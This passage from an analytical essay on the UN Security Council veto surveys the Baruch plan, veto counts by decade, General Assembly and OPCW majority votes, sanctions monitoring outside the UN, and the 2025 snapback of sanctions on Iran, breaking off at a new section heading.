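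Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch insisted on adding penalties. On 14 June 1946 he told the Commission that the world needed "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. His list of offences included possessing a bomb, separating material for one, seizing the authority's plants and obstructing its work. Permanent members would lose their veto over punishment but keep it on everything else. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was operating.

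Acheson thought the punishment clause added nothing except a reason for Moscow to refuse. Punishing a great power meant going to war with it, which the other states could decide to do whether or not a treaty mentioned it.

Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the steps in the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy every existing bomb within three months. Each government would punish its own violators under its own laws, and the Security Council would keep its veto. In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic international inspection of declared mines and plants, but it still rejected international ownership and penalties that a veto could not block.

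Each government wanted the other to take the dangerous step first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its secret bomb project while the United States kept its weapons and promised to surrender them later. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its weapons without a dependable way to find a hidden Soviet programme. Even after the United States disarmed, its scientists would have known how to build a bomb. Soviet leaders therefore had to fear a lasting American advantage that retaliating later would not protect them from.

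The Commission approved the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In May 1948 it reported that the talks had reached an impasse. On 22 June 1948 the Security Council voted on a resolution that would have accepted the Commission's reports as the basis for international control. Nine members voted for it, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Ukraine, a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, also voted against. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb fourteen months later.

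The veto of 1948 had little effect, because the plan needed a treaty and Moscow could have declined to sign one whatever the Council decided. The plan probably did not fail because of the punishment clause alone, either. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argues that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Baruch, for his part, would not bargain over the veto.

Still, the nine-to-two vote helps explain why Moscow found the clause unacceptable. Baruch's rule would have applied equally to all five permanent members, but in the 1940s only the Soviet Union could expect a majority to vote to punish it. The United States was offering to give up a protection it did not need then but would have needed badly twenty-five years later.

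### Who vetoed what

The UN's own count, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list, leaves out some votes on amendments, including sixteen vetoes cast on a single day in December 1955. The table below includes them, using the vote-by-vote record in *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council meetings* (2025), from SCProcedure, a reference work on the Council's practice. It also adds the vetoes of 2026, but omits two vetoes that members cast in private on the choice of a secretary-general.

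| Decade | Soviet Union / Russia | United States | United Kingdom | France | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s (from 1946) | 43 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 45 |
| 1950s | 42 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 47 |
| 1960s | 18 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 1970s | 7 | 21 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 49 |
| 1980s | 4 | 46 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 72 |
| 1990s | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 2000s | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| 2010s | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 31 |
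| 2020s (to 30 October 2026) | 19 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 35 |
| **Total** | **158** | **94** | **30** | **18** | **23** | **323** |

The number of early Soviet vetoes overstates Soviet obstruction. Of the 85 Soviet vetoes before 1960, 49 blocked applications for UN membership. Western governments were keeping Soviet allies out at the time without using the veto, because they and friendly Council members could withhold the seven votes an applicant needed. The Soviet Union responded by vetoing countries such as Ireland, Italy and Japan, some of them several times. In December 1955, the two sides broke the deadlock with a bargain that admitted sixteen states at once.

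The American zeros likewise reflect the West's position in the Council rather than restraint. The UK Government paper calls the West's ability to influence the Council without much use of the veto the most noticeable feature of the first two decades. Then the colonies became independent, joined the UN and gained seats on an enlarged Council, where they pressed for action against white rule in southern Africa and on behalf of the Palestinians. The United States cast its first veto on 17 March 1970, alongside Britain, over Southern Rhodesia. By the end of 1989 it had cast 67, of which 28 concerned Israel and its neighbours, 20 concerned southern Africa and 11 blocked criticism of American actions in Nicaragua, Grenada, Libya and Panama. Democracies and one-party states have both used the veto freely when in the minority.

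Permanent members also used the veto to protect themselves in two major crises in 1956. On 30 October, a day after Israel invaded Egypt, Britain and France vetoed an American draft that called on Israel to withdraw and on other states not to use force. Britain and France were about to attack Egypt themselves. On 4 November, the Soviet Union vetoed a call for it to withdraw from Hungary, where its army was crushing an uprising. The General Assembly took up both crises under a procedure called Uniting for Peace and demanded withdrawal in each. Britain and France left Egypt within weeks, largely because the United States refused to support the pound until they did. Soviet troops stayed in Hungary because the Soviet Union did not depend on a stronger state that was willing to put similar pressure on it.

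In August 1968 ten of the Council's fifteen members voted to condemn the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and in January 1980 thirteen voted for the withdrawal of foreign troops from Afghanistan. The Soviet Union vetoed both drafts. Six days after the second vote it also vetoed sanctions on Iran, which was holding American diplomats hostage, so the United States and its allies imposed their own.

### What got through

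The Council's one large military action of the Cold War happened because a permanent member was absent. The Soviet Union had been boycotting meetings since January 1950 because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat after losing the civil war to the communists. When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June, the Council demanded that it withdraw. Two days later the Council recommended that members help South Korea, and in July it asked the United States to command the force. Sixteen countries sent combat troops. The Soviet delegate came back on 1 August, and in September he vetoed a further resolution on the war.

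That August, Stalin claimed in a letter to Klement Gottwald, the Czechoslovak president, that he had stayed away on purpose to let the Americans entangle themselves in Korea. He may have been excusing a mistake. No permanent member has tried a long boycott since.

Apart from Korea, the Council used its compulsory powers mainly against two white-minority governments in southern Africa. Rhodesia's white settlers declared independence from Britain in 1965. In April 1966 the Council authorized Britain to stop tankers carrying oil for Rhodesia to the port of Beira, and that December it imposed its first mandatory economic sanctions. Britain had asked for both measures but vetoed later draft resolutions that went further than it wanted.

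The sanctions lasted until 1979, partly because other governments helped Rhodesia evade them. South Africa and Portugal, which ruled neighbouring Mozambique until 1975, continued to let goods through. In 1971 the United States Congress passed a law that allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome, openly breaching a Council decision that the American government had voted for. The law stood until 1977, and the Council did not punish the United States for it.

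Western governments were more protective of South Africa, an important trading partner. On 31 October 1977 France, Britain and the United States vetoed three draft resolutions that would have imposed broad sanctions on it. Four days later they joined a unanimous vote for a mandatory arms embargo, the Council's first mandatory sanctions on a UN member. The embargo made weapons more expensive for South Africa, which responded by building up its own arms industry.

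### The Council since 1990

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar, counted only 24 resolutions in the Council's first 44 years that cited Chapter VII or used its terms. By 1993 the Council was adopting that many every year, and it has adopted several hundred since 1990. The change began when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Soviet Union, which had long armed Iraq, voted for sanctions within days and in November voted to authorize the use of force. Between the end of May 1990 and May 1993, no permanent member cast a veto in public.

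The Council also became busier. It adopted 646 resolutions up to the end of 1989. By 30 January 2026 it had reached resolution 2815, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026). Before 1990 vetoes stopped about three proposals for every ten resolutions the Council adopted, and since then they have stopped about one for every thirty. The improvement is smaller than these ratios suggest, because many modern resolutions merely renew a peacekeeping mission or a sanctions committee for another year, and diplomats have learned not to force a vote they expect to lose.

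Vetoes became common again after the civil war in Syria began in 2011. Russia has cast 38 since then, about half of them on Syria. China has cast 18 since 2007, all together with Russia. The United States has cast nine in the 2020s, seven of them on the war in Gaza. SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists 320 vetoes through 7 April 2026, when Russia and China vetoed a draft on the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the two governments also blocked a panel of experts on Iran sanctions in September. Russia's veto on Western Sahara in October brought the total to 323.

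Permanent members have often used these later vetoes to close bodies that already existed. A UN mission normally has a mandate for a fixed period, so any one of the five can end it by vetoing renewal. Russia closed a sixteen-year-old observer mission in Georgia this way in 2009, the year after it fought a war there, and in 2024 it ended the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Europa Press' *Rusia defiende su veto a la resolución de EEUU sobre el Sáhara* reported that the mandate of the Western Sahara mission, which had operated for 35 years, had lapsed by 10 November 2026. Russia and the United States each blamed the other's position, but neither could renew the mandate alone.

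### Failure, or the price of keeping the powers inside

Critics of the veto regard this record as a failure. The founders created the Council to stop aggression, and it could do nothing when permanent members invaded Hungary, Egypt, Czechoslovakia, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The veto's defenders reply that trying to act would have been worse. Inis Claude made the classic case for this view in *Swords into Plowshares* (1956), a study of international organization. He preferred a stalemated Council to one whose majority might drag the world into a war against a great power.

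There is reasonably good evidence that the veto kept the great powers in the United Nations. Between the wars, three great powers left the League and a fourth was expelled. No permanent member has left the United Nations in eighty years, although each has at some point faced a large majority against it. The Soviet boycott of 1950 also supports this conclusion, since it lasted less than seven months and ended after the Soviet Union saw what the Council could do without it. A state with a veto has a strong reason to attend and use it. But membership also demands little of the five, and they might have stayed for a public platform and a place to negotiate.

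The claim that the veto prevented wars is much harder to support. The Korean War comes closest to testing it. The Council authorized that war without Soviet consent, and within five months the UN force was fighting the army of communist China, which had no vote because Taiwan held its seat. This was roughly what Claude feared. Soviet pilots secretly took part, but the fighting never spread to a general war with the Soviet Union because Washington and Moscow both took care to contain it. In 1956 President Eisenhower did not intend to fight for Hungary, and a resolution would not have changed his mind. Nuclear weapons and ordinary caution are enough to explain why nobody launched an enforcement war against a permanent member.

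The defence also covers only a fraction of the vetoes. Nobody would have gone to war with China over military observers for Guatemala, which China vetoed in 1997 because Guatemala had let Taiwan attend the signing of its peace agreement. The resolution commemorating the Srebrenica massacre, which Russia vetoed in 2015, carried no danger of war either. Vetoes on behalf of allies are more serious. In the autumn of 2017 Russia used three to shut down the inquiry into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. A great power might well have fought to defend an important ally, but it is hard to believe that Russia would have fought over the renewal of an inquiry. A narrower veto could have protected the five permanent members from enforcement without letting them stop investigations. Australia asked for something close to this in 1945.

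In the repeated game, a permanent member can use its veto to make the Council's detection lag infinite, both for itself and for any state it protects. Its rivals then have to decide for themselves whether to punish a violation. Abolishing the veto would remove a legal obstacle to a collective response, but some state would still have to be willing to respond. At the end of 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, the United States had about 170 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had hardly any. American officials discussed a preventive attack, and Truman rejected it. His government would have faced much the same choice if Baruch's treaty, which allowed no veto over punishment, had been in force.

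## Acting without the Council's consent

A veto stops the Security Council from acting, but other governments can still respond. Since 1950 they have taken blocked disputes to the UN General Assembly, outvoted permanent members in treaty organizations where no state has a veto, and formed coalitions to monitor sanctions or fight. They have had some success against smaller states and much less against the permanent members.

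| Route | Who decides | Legal force | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Two-thirds of the members voting | Recommendation, except on the UN's own bodies and budget | Any government that chooses to |
| Treaty organization | Usually two-thirds of the members voting | Binding within the limits of the treaty | The organization's staff and its members |
| Monitoring coalition | The participating governments | None | The same governments, under their own laws |
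| Force without authorization | The attacking governments | None; lawful only as self-defence | Their own armed forces |

### The General Assembly

After the Soviet Union returned to the Council in August 1950, the United States proposed resolution 377 (V), known as Uniting for Peace, to get round further vetoes on Korea. The Assembly adopted it on 3 November by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. If disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from dealing with a threat to the peace, the resolution allows the Assembly to take up the matter at once and recommend a collective response. The Assembly can recommend armed force if there has been an act of aggression or other breach of the peace. When it isn't sitting, a majority of UN members or any nine members of the Council (originally seven) can call it into emergency session within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call a session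 is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

The Soviet delegation objected that the Charter requires the Assembly to refer to the Council any question that needs action. The International Court of Justice accepted part of this argument in a 1962 advisory opinion. The judges held that only the Council can order enforcement, but that the Assembly can recommend measures and organize peacekeeping with the consent of the states concerned.

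The Assembly held its first two emergency sessions in November 1956. On 31 October, seven Council members, the minimum needed, had voted to send it the Suez crisis over the opposition of Britain and France. Two days later the Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5, and within days it had created a UN Emergency Force to supervise the withdrawal. The force could not have driven out the British and French armies, but it gave their governments someone to hand over to, which was easier to explain at home than a retreat under American financial pressure. It entered Egypt with the government's permission and left in 1967 when Egypt withdrew that permission.

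The Assembly voted 50 to 8 for a Soviet withdrawal from Hungary and asked the secretary-general to investigate. The government that Soviet troops had installed in Budapest refused to admit his observers, so a UN committee interviewed refugees instead and published a detailed account of the invasion in 1957. The Assembly endorsed the account, but Soviet troops stayed in Hungary until 1991.

In January 1980, 104 members of the General Assembly voted for the withdrawal of foreign troops from Afghanistan. The last Soviet soldiers left nine years later. In 1981, after Britain, France and the United States had vetoed sanctions on South Africa over its rule in Namibia, the Assembly called on every member to impose them. The three governments had no duty to comply, and none imposed the comprehensive sanctions the Assembly wanted.

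On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council voted 11 to 1, with 3 abstentions, to call an emergency session of the General Assembly. On 2 March the Assembly demanded by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, that Russia withdraw. In October, 143 members voted to reject Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions. Members were more hesitant about resolutions with practical consequences, and 73 abstained that November when the Assembly recommended that Russia pay reparations. In February 2025 the United States voted against a resolution from Ukraine and its European allies, which passed with 93 votes.

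These votes did not cause the sanctions on Russia. The United States and the European Union had announced their main early measures, including a freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves, before the vote of 2 March. Most of the 141 governments that voted for withdrawal never imposed sanctions. India, which abstained, began buying far more Russian oil.

The Assembly could impose one penalty directly, because it elects the members of the UN Human Rights Council. In April 2022 it suspended Russia from that body by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. No permanent member of the Security Council had lost a seat this way before. Russia announced the same day that it was leaving, and it continued the war.

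### Majority votes on chemical weapons

Treaty organizations can sometimes go further than the Assembly, because their members have already accepted specific obligations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers a treaty with 193 members. Every member can vote in its conference, 41 sit on its executive council, and a technical secretariat carries out inspections. No member can veto the ordinary decisions of the conference or the executive council.

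Between 2015 and 2017, a joint UN–OPCW inquiry authorized by the Security Council found Syrian government forces responsible for four chemical attacks. The last, at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, used the nerve agent sarin. After Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the inquiry's renewal, the OPCW could still determine whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but it had no mandate to identify who had used them.

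Eleven governments called a special session of the conference in June 2018, three months after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, records that opponents proposed five amendments and lost every vote by more than three to one. The conference then adopted a British draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The draft needed two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, so 71 would have been enough. Russia, China, India and South Africa were among those opposed, and fewer than half of the treaty's members voted in favour.

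The conference's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, requires the OPCW secretariat to try to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Elsewhere, the secretariat can help identify the attackers only if the state where the attack happened asks it to. A permanent member can therefore keep investigators away from an attack on its own soil, but if its agents or soldiers carry out an attack in another state, it can't stop that state from asking for help.

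Kalamanov (2018), the head of the Russian delegation, objected in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* that the treaty gave the OPCW no power to assign blame and that members could add that power only by amending the treaty. He also argued that attribution was part of the Security Council's exclusive right to take coercive measures against states. Either rule would have restored Russia's veto, because any member can block an amendment by voting against it at the amending conference, and Russia can veto Security Council decisions.

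Kalamanov's legal case was not especially strong. The treaty allows the conference to decide any matter within the treaty's scope and to review compliance, and naming the state behind an attack doesn't coerce anyone. Still, Russia had a reasonable complaint, because governments don't know exactly what they are agreeing to when they join an organization if two-thirds of those voting can enlarge its powers.

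Opponents of the decision then tried to block its funding. That October, 27 of the executive council's 41 members voted for a budget that would pay for the new work, one short of the two-thirds required. The full conference passed the budget in November by 99 votes to 27. McLeish also describes an earlier Russian operation against the OPCW. On 13 April, about ten weeks before the vote on attribution, Dutch officers caught members of Russian military intelligence near the OPCW's headquarters, preparing to hack its networks. The officers escorted them out of the country.

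In April 2020 the OPCW's new investigation team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked Ltamenah in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. The executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind these attacks and any others it still had, and to correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this, as the conference recorded in the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021).

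On 21 April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the executive council and to hold office. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions; Russia and China voted against. The OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).

The suspension came four years after the attacks, and Syria lost only some votes and offices. In the repeated game, its payoff after punishment was almost as good as its payoff from cheating unnoticed. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government opened sites and archives. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Assad's officials had declared 26 locations. The OPCW has reason to think there were another 100, according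 to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after it had met all three demands. Abdulghany reports in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the secretariat's 26 questions were still open at the end of June 2026. The executive council restored the rights anyway on 9 July, by consensus. The conference had authorized it to do so the previous November, and had declared in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that this set no precedent. This was a sensible way to treat a cooperative new government, but members could also use their power to waive penalties when there is no good reason to.

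OPCW members have also voted against Russia itself. It missed re-election to the executive council by one vote in 2023 and has lost every election since. On 24 November 2026 it received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). Russia remains a party to the treaty. UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body* reports that Ukraine accuses Russia of using banned chemicals at the front and wants the OPCW to identify those responsible. The OPCW has confirmed finding a toxic substance in samples from the combat zone.

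### Monitoring North Korea outside the UN

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remained in force, because lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. That October these three governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) with Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea.

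The old panel included Russian and Chinese experts. They could water down its findings, but their participation also made the findings harder to dismiss. The MSMT relies on public sources and information from its member governments. Some Council members seem to feel that it lacks the authority of a body the Council created, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

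The MSMT has published three reports. The first, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. In the second, that October, the MSMT estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion in nine months, including $1.4 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange, as Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* reported.

The third concerned workers abroad, whom the Council had required every country to send home by 2019. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were still working in at least 17 countries and had earned 450 to 800 million dollars in 2025. Nearly all were in China and Russia, and some were making drones in Russian factories. The team notified 35 countries before publication and included any substantive replies.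 Its highest estimate of the number of workers is almost three times its lowest, which suggests that outsiders can learn little when host governments don't want them to look.

Governments have acted on these subjects under their own laws. In October 2026 the eleven members and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions over North Korea's hacking and overseas labour, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). There is little sign so far that North Korea has cut back. American officials said that it stole another 400 million dollars in the three months after the second report, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). About 10,000 new North Korean workers arrived in China between January 2025 and January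 2026. It would be unfair to blame the change of monitors, since North Korea also built up its nuclear arsenal during the fifteen years that the UN panel was monitoring it.

Western governments may take the same approach to Iran. After Russia and China blocked the expert panel on Iran in September 2026, the French ambassador said France would study how to ensure the sanctions are enforced. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions a team modelled on the MSMT as one possibility.

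### Force without authorization

The Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two exceptions. The Council can authorize it, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

In 1998 the Council imposed an arms embargo on Yugoslavia and demanded an end to the fighting in Kosovo, where government forces were attacking Albanian guerrillas and civilians. Russia and China would not agree to authorize force. NATO began bombing anyway on 24 March 1999 and continued for 78 days. Two days into the campaign, the Council rejected, by 12 votes to 3, a Russian draft resolution demanding that the bombing stop. Yugoslavia withdrew its forces from Kosovo in June, and the Council then put the territory under UN administration, with a NATO-led force to keep order. Russia voted for this and China abstained.

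Yugoslavia had not attacked any NATO member, so NATO could not claim self-defence. Britain argued that states may use force in exceptional cases to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. Critics replied that the Charter contains no such exception and that powerful states would abuse one. Some of NATO's defenders pointed to the defeat of the Russian draft, but the Council did not authorize the war by declining to condemn it. In 2000 an independent commission under Richard Goldstone and Carl Tham called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". Russian leaders later cited Kosovo to justify recognizing two breakaway regions of Georgia and annexing Crimea.

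Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military commanders on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Neither had asked the Council for authority. Israel said it had to stop Iran from getting a bomb, and the United States told the Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel. Many international lawyers rejected these claims. On a common reading of Article 51, a state may strike first against an imminent attack but not against a weapon its enemy might build and use later. In March 2025, the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

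Defenders of the strikes said that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict, having exchanged missile attacks in 2024. They also argued that a state can't safely wait until a nuclear attack is imminent. This second argument is about preventing a rival from gaining a lasting advantage that retaliation can't undo. But if every government could act on this argument, a state that was gaining strength could be attacked at any time, even if it kept its agreements.

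Since the strikes, UN inspectors have been unable to verify the status of Iran's nuclear material, including 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A longer war began in early 2026 and, according to Business Standard, had reached a stalemate by mid-September.

### When the target is a permanent member

These methods weaken the protection that a permanent member's veto gives to the states it supports. Russia could not protect Assad from the OPCW or Yugoslavia from NATO. The permanent members themselves have lost little more than elections and seats on committees. Only Britain and France, in 1956, abandoned a military operation after the General Assembly told them to, and they depended on another permanent member, the United States, which wanted them to withdraw.

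The Assembly once had a way to penalize a permanent member. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a state that falls two years behind on its contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. The Soviet Union refused to pay for the UN forces in Egypt and the Congo, arguing that only the Council could direct and finance such operations. In a 1962 opinion, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to five that the costs were ordinary UN expenses, which the Assembly could charge to every member.

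By 1964 the Soviet Union was two years behind on its payments, and it hinted that it might leave the UN if it lost its vote. The United States at first insisted that the rule be applied and the vote taken away. The other members were anxious to avoid a confrontation, so the Assembly conducted almost an entire session without voting. In August 1965 the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, dropped the demand and reserved the United States' right to withhold money in future. The penalty was small and the Court had rejected the Soviet Union's main legal argument, but most members cared more about keeping the Soviet Union in the organization than about making it pay.

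Permanent members can also cripple a body by not paying their contributions, even when they support its decisions. The United States backed the OPCW's measures against Assad's government, but by October 2026 it had paid only a fifth of that year's contribution of 17 million euros. The next month the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its budget, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). She planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors were preparing to destroy weapons that Assad had hidden.

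## Penalties that take effect unless states agree to stop them

When the Security Council votes on new sanctions, a permanent member can use its veto to protect the accused state. But if suspended sanctions will return automatically unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, a permanent member can use its veto to ensure that they return. Negotiators wrote such a rule, called a snapback clause, into the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a similar rule, called reverse consensus, under which a decision takes effect unless every member agrees to stop it.

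### The snapback procedure

Iran would not limit its nuclear programme while UN sanctions stayed in force, and Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto new ones if Iran later cheated. The solution, as Just Security, an online law journal, explains, was a way to restore the old sanctions that nobody could block. The Council adopted it unanimously in July 2015, so Russia and China both voted for it. The text of resolution 2231, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out these steps:

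1. Any state that is a participant in the deal notifies the Council that it believes another participant is guilty of "significant non-performance".
2. A 30-day clock starts. If no Council member has submitted a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on the draft. A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto it.
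4. If no such resolution passes, six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The complaining state can keep sanctions from returning by reporting before the deadline that the problem has been solved. Restored sanctions don't apply retroactively to contracts that were lawful when signed. Unless a state used the snapback clause first, the arrangement was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the Council would drop Iran's nuclear programme from its agenda the same day.

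The United States tried to use the snapback clause in August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. The Security Council resolution endorsing the deal listed the United States by name among the participants, and the United States (2020) argued that this gave it a right that its withdrawal could not alter. According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, Britain, France and Germany answered that the American notice "would be incapable of legal effect". Russia and China also rejected it. The Council never voted on a draft to continue sanctions relief, the secretary-general took no steps to restore the sanctions, and almost every government ignored Washington's announcement that they were back. The clause was supposed to restore sanctions without anyone's approval, but it could not do so until enough governments and UN officials accepted that a participant had triggered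 it.

### Six years, then thirty days

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and inspectors reported the breaches almost immediately. Britain, France and Germany waited until 2025 to trigger snapback. In the repeated game, this delay has the same effect as a six-year detection lag.

The E3 had reasons to wait. They could restore all the sanctions or none, and Iran had said, in a statement noted in the resolution, that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying with the deal. Using the clause therefore meant giving up what remained of the agreement. The United States had also reimposed its own, much heavier sanctions in 2018, so the threat of UN sanctions had less effect on Iran than the negotiators had expected.

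The clause took 30 days to run, so the E3 had to invoke it by mid-September 2025 for it to take effect before it expired. On 28 August the E3 (2025) notified the Council, "based on clear factual evidence", that Iran was in significant non-performance. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In September Iran agreed new inspection arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, but according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), these set no deadlines for Iran, and nobody could have verified them before the 30 days ran out.

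South Korea, the Council's president that month, submitted the required draft resolution. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, which was the evening of 27 September in New York, so official documents give both dates.

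Neither draft came close to the nine votes it needed, so no permanent member needed to use its veto. Snapback was still decisive, because if the E3 had needed a new sanctions resolution, Russia or China could have vetoed it, however many members were in favour.

### Whether the sanctions came back

Russia, China and Iran deny that any of this had legal effect. Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 11 August 2025*, set out the Russian case before the E3 had acted. He argued that the resolution has to be read together with the nuclear deal because the deal is annexed to it. Under paragraph 36 of the deal, a complaint goes first to a Joint Commission of the participants, then to foreign ministers or an advisory board, and only then to the Council. The E3 had invoked this procedure in January 2020 but had never completed it. Polyanskiy also argued that the E3 could not enforce a deal they were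 breaking, since they had gone along with American sanctions and in October 2023 had kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift. In his view, Iran's breaches were a lawful response to the American withdrawal.

The E3 relied on the resolution's wording. Paragraph 11 requires only a notification from a participant that "believes" there is significant non-performance, and the British representative told the Council that nothing more was needed. The E3 (2025) later said they had followed the procedure "to the letter". They also maintained that the dispute procedure had been properly activated in 2020, citing a statement by the deal's coordinator to that effect.

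Sedehi (2026) points out in *UN Sanctions on Iran* that the Europeans (the E3) set an awkward precedent for themselves. When Iran cut back its commitments after the American withdrawal, they objected that it had not first exhausted the dispute procedure. But the International Court of Justice has been wary of the "clean hands" doctrine, the idea that a party in breach can't enforce its rights, and Sedehi thinks Iran's supporters would do better to appeal to reciprocity and good faith.

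The E3 have the better argument from the text. Paragraph 10 of the resolution only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures, while paragraphs 11 and 12 set out what the Council "decides". Russia's reading would also defeat the purpose of the clause. Polyanskiy wrote that the dispute procedure had gaps which the participants would have to fix by consensus before anyone could use it. Iran was one of those participants, so it could have blocked its own punishment indefinitely. Still, the complaint about European conduct has some force, and no court has ruled on any of these arguments.

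Polyanskiy also raised a more important objection than the procedural ones. The restored resolutions have no end date, and the Council can lift them only by passing a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. A penalty is supposed to give the offender a reason to comply again, but Iran now has to expect that the sanctions might stay even if it complies, unless all three governments are satisfied.

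### A committee without a chair

The UN secretariat notified member states in September 2025 that the old resolutions applied again, which it had not done in 2020. But sanctions also need someone to update the list of targets, rule on exemptions and investigate violations. For Iran, this is the job of a committee of all Council members, assisted by a panel of experts. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist in Washington, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel.

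The sanctions committee decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision proposed by the chair by objecting within ten days. Russia and China said the committee no longer existed, so the Council could not agree on a chair, and the dispute also delayed the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees in 2026. In March the United States, as Council president for the month, took over the chair's functions and drafted a report. Russia and China objected to the report and blocked the Council's programme of work for the month, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In April they opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected eight experts the secretariat had proposed for the panel.

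They had less success keeping the Council from discussing Iran, because they could not veto the agenda. In both March and June, the Council voted 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to go ahead with a meeting.

The panel's mandate, unlike the committee's, had to be renewed every year. On 17 September 2026 an American draft to renew it won 11 votes, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, but Russia and China vetoed it. The Council had set up the original panel in 2010, and it worked until the nuclear deal. The vetoes ended the panel restored in September 2025, which never had any members. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that the United States will concentrate on getting a chair appointed and the list updated, but Russia and China can obstruct both.

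The week before, the IAEA's board had voted to report Iran to the Council, its first such referral in twenty years, according to The National (2026). Two permanent members did not accept that Iran's nuclear programme was still a matter for the Council.

### What the restored sanctions changed

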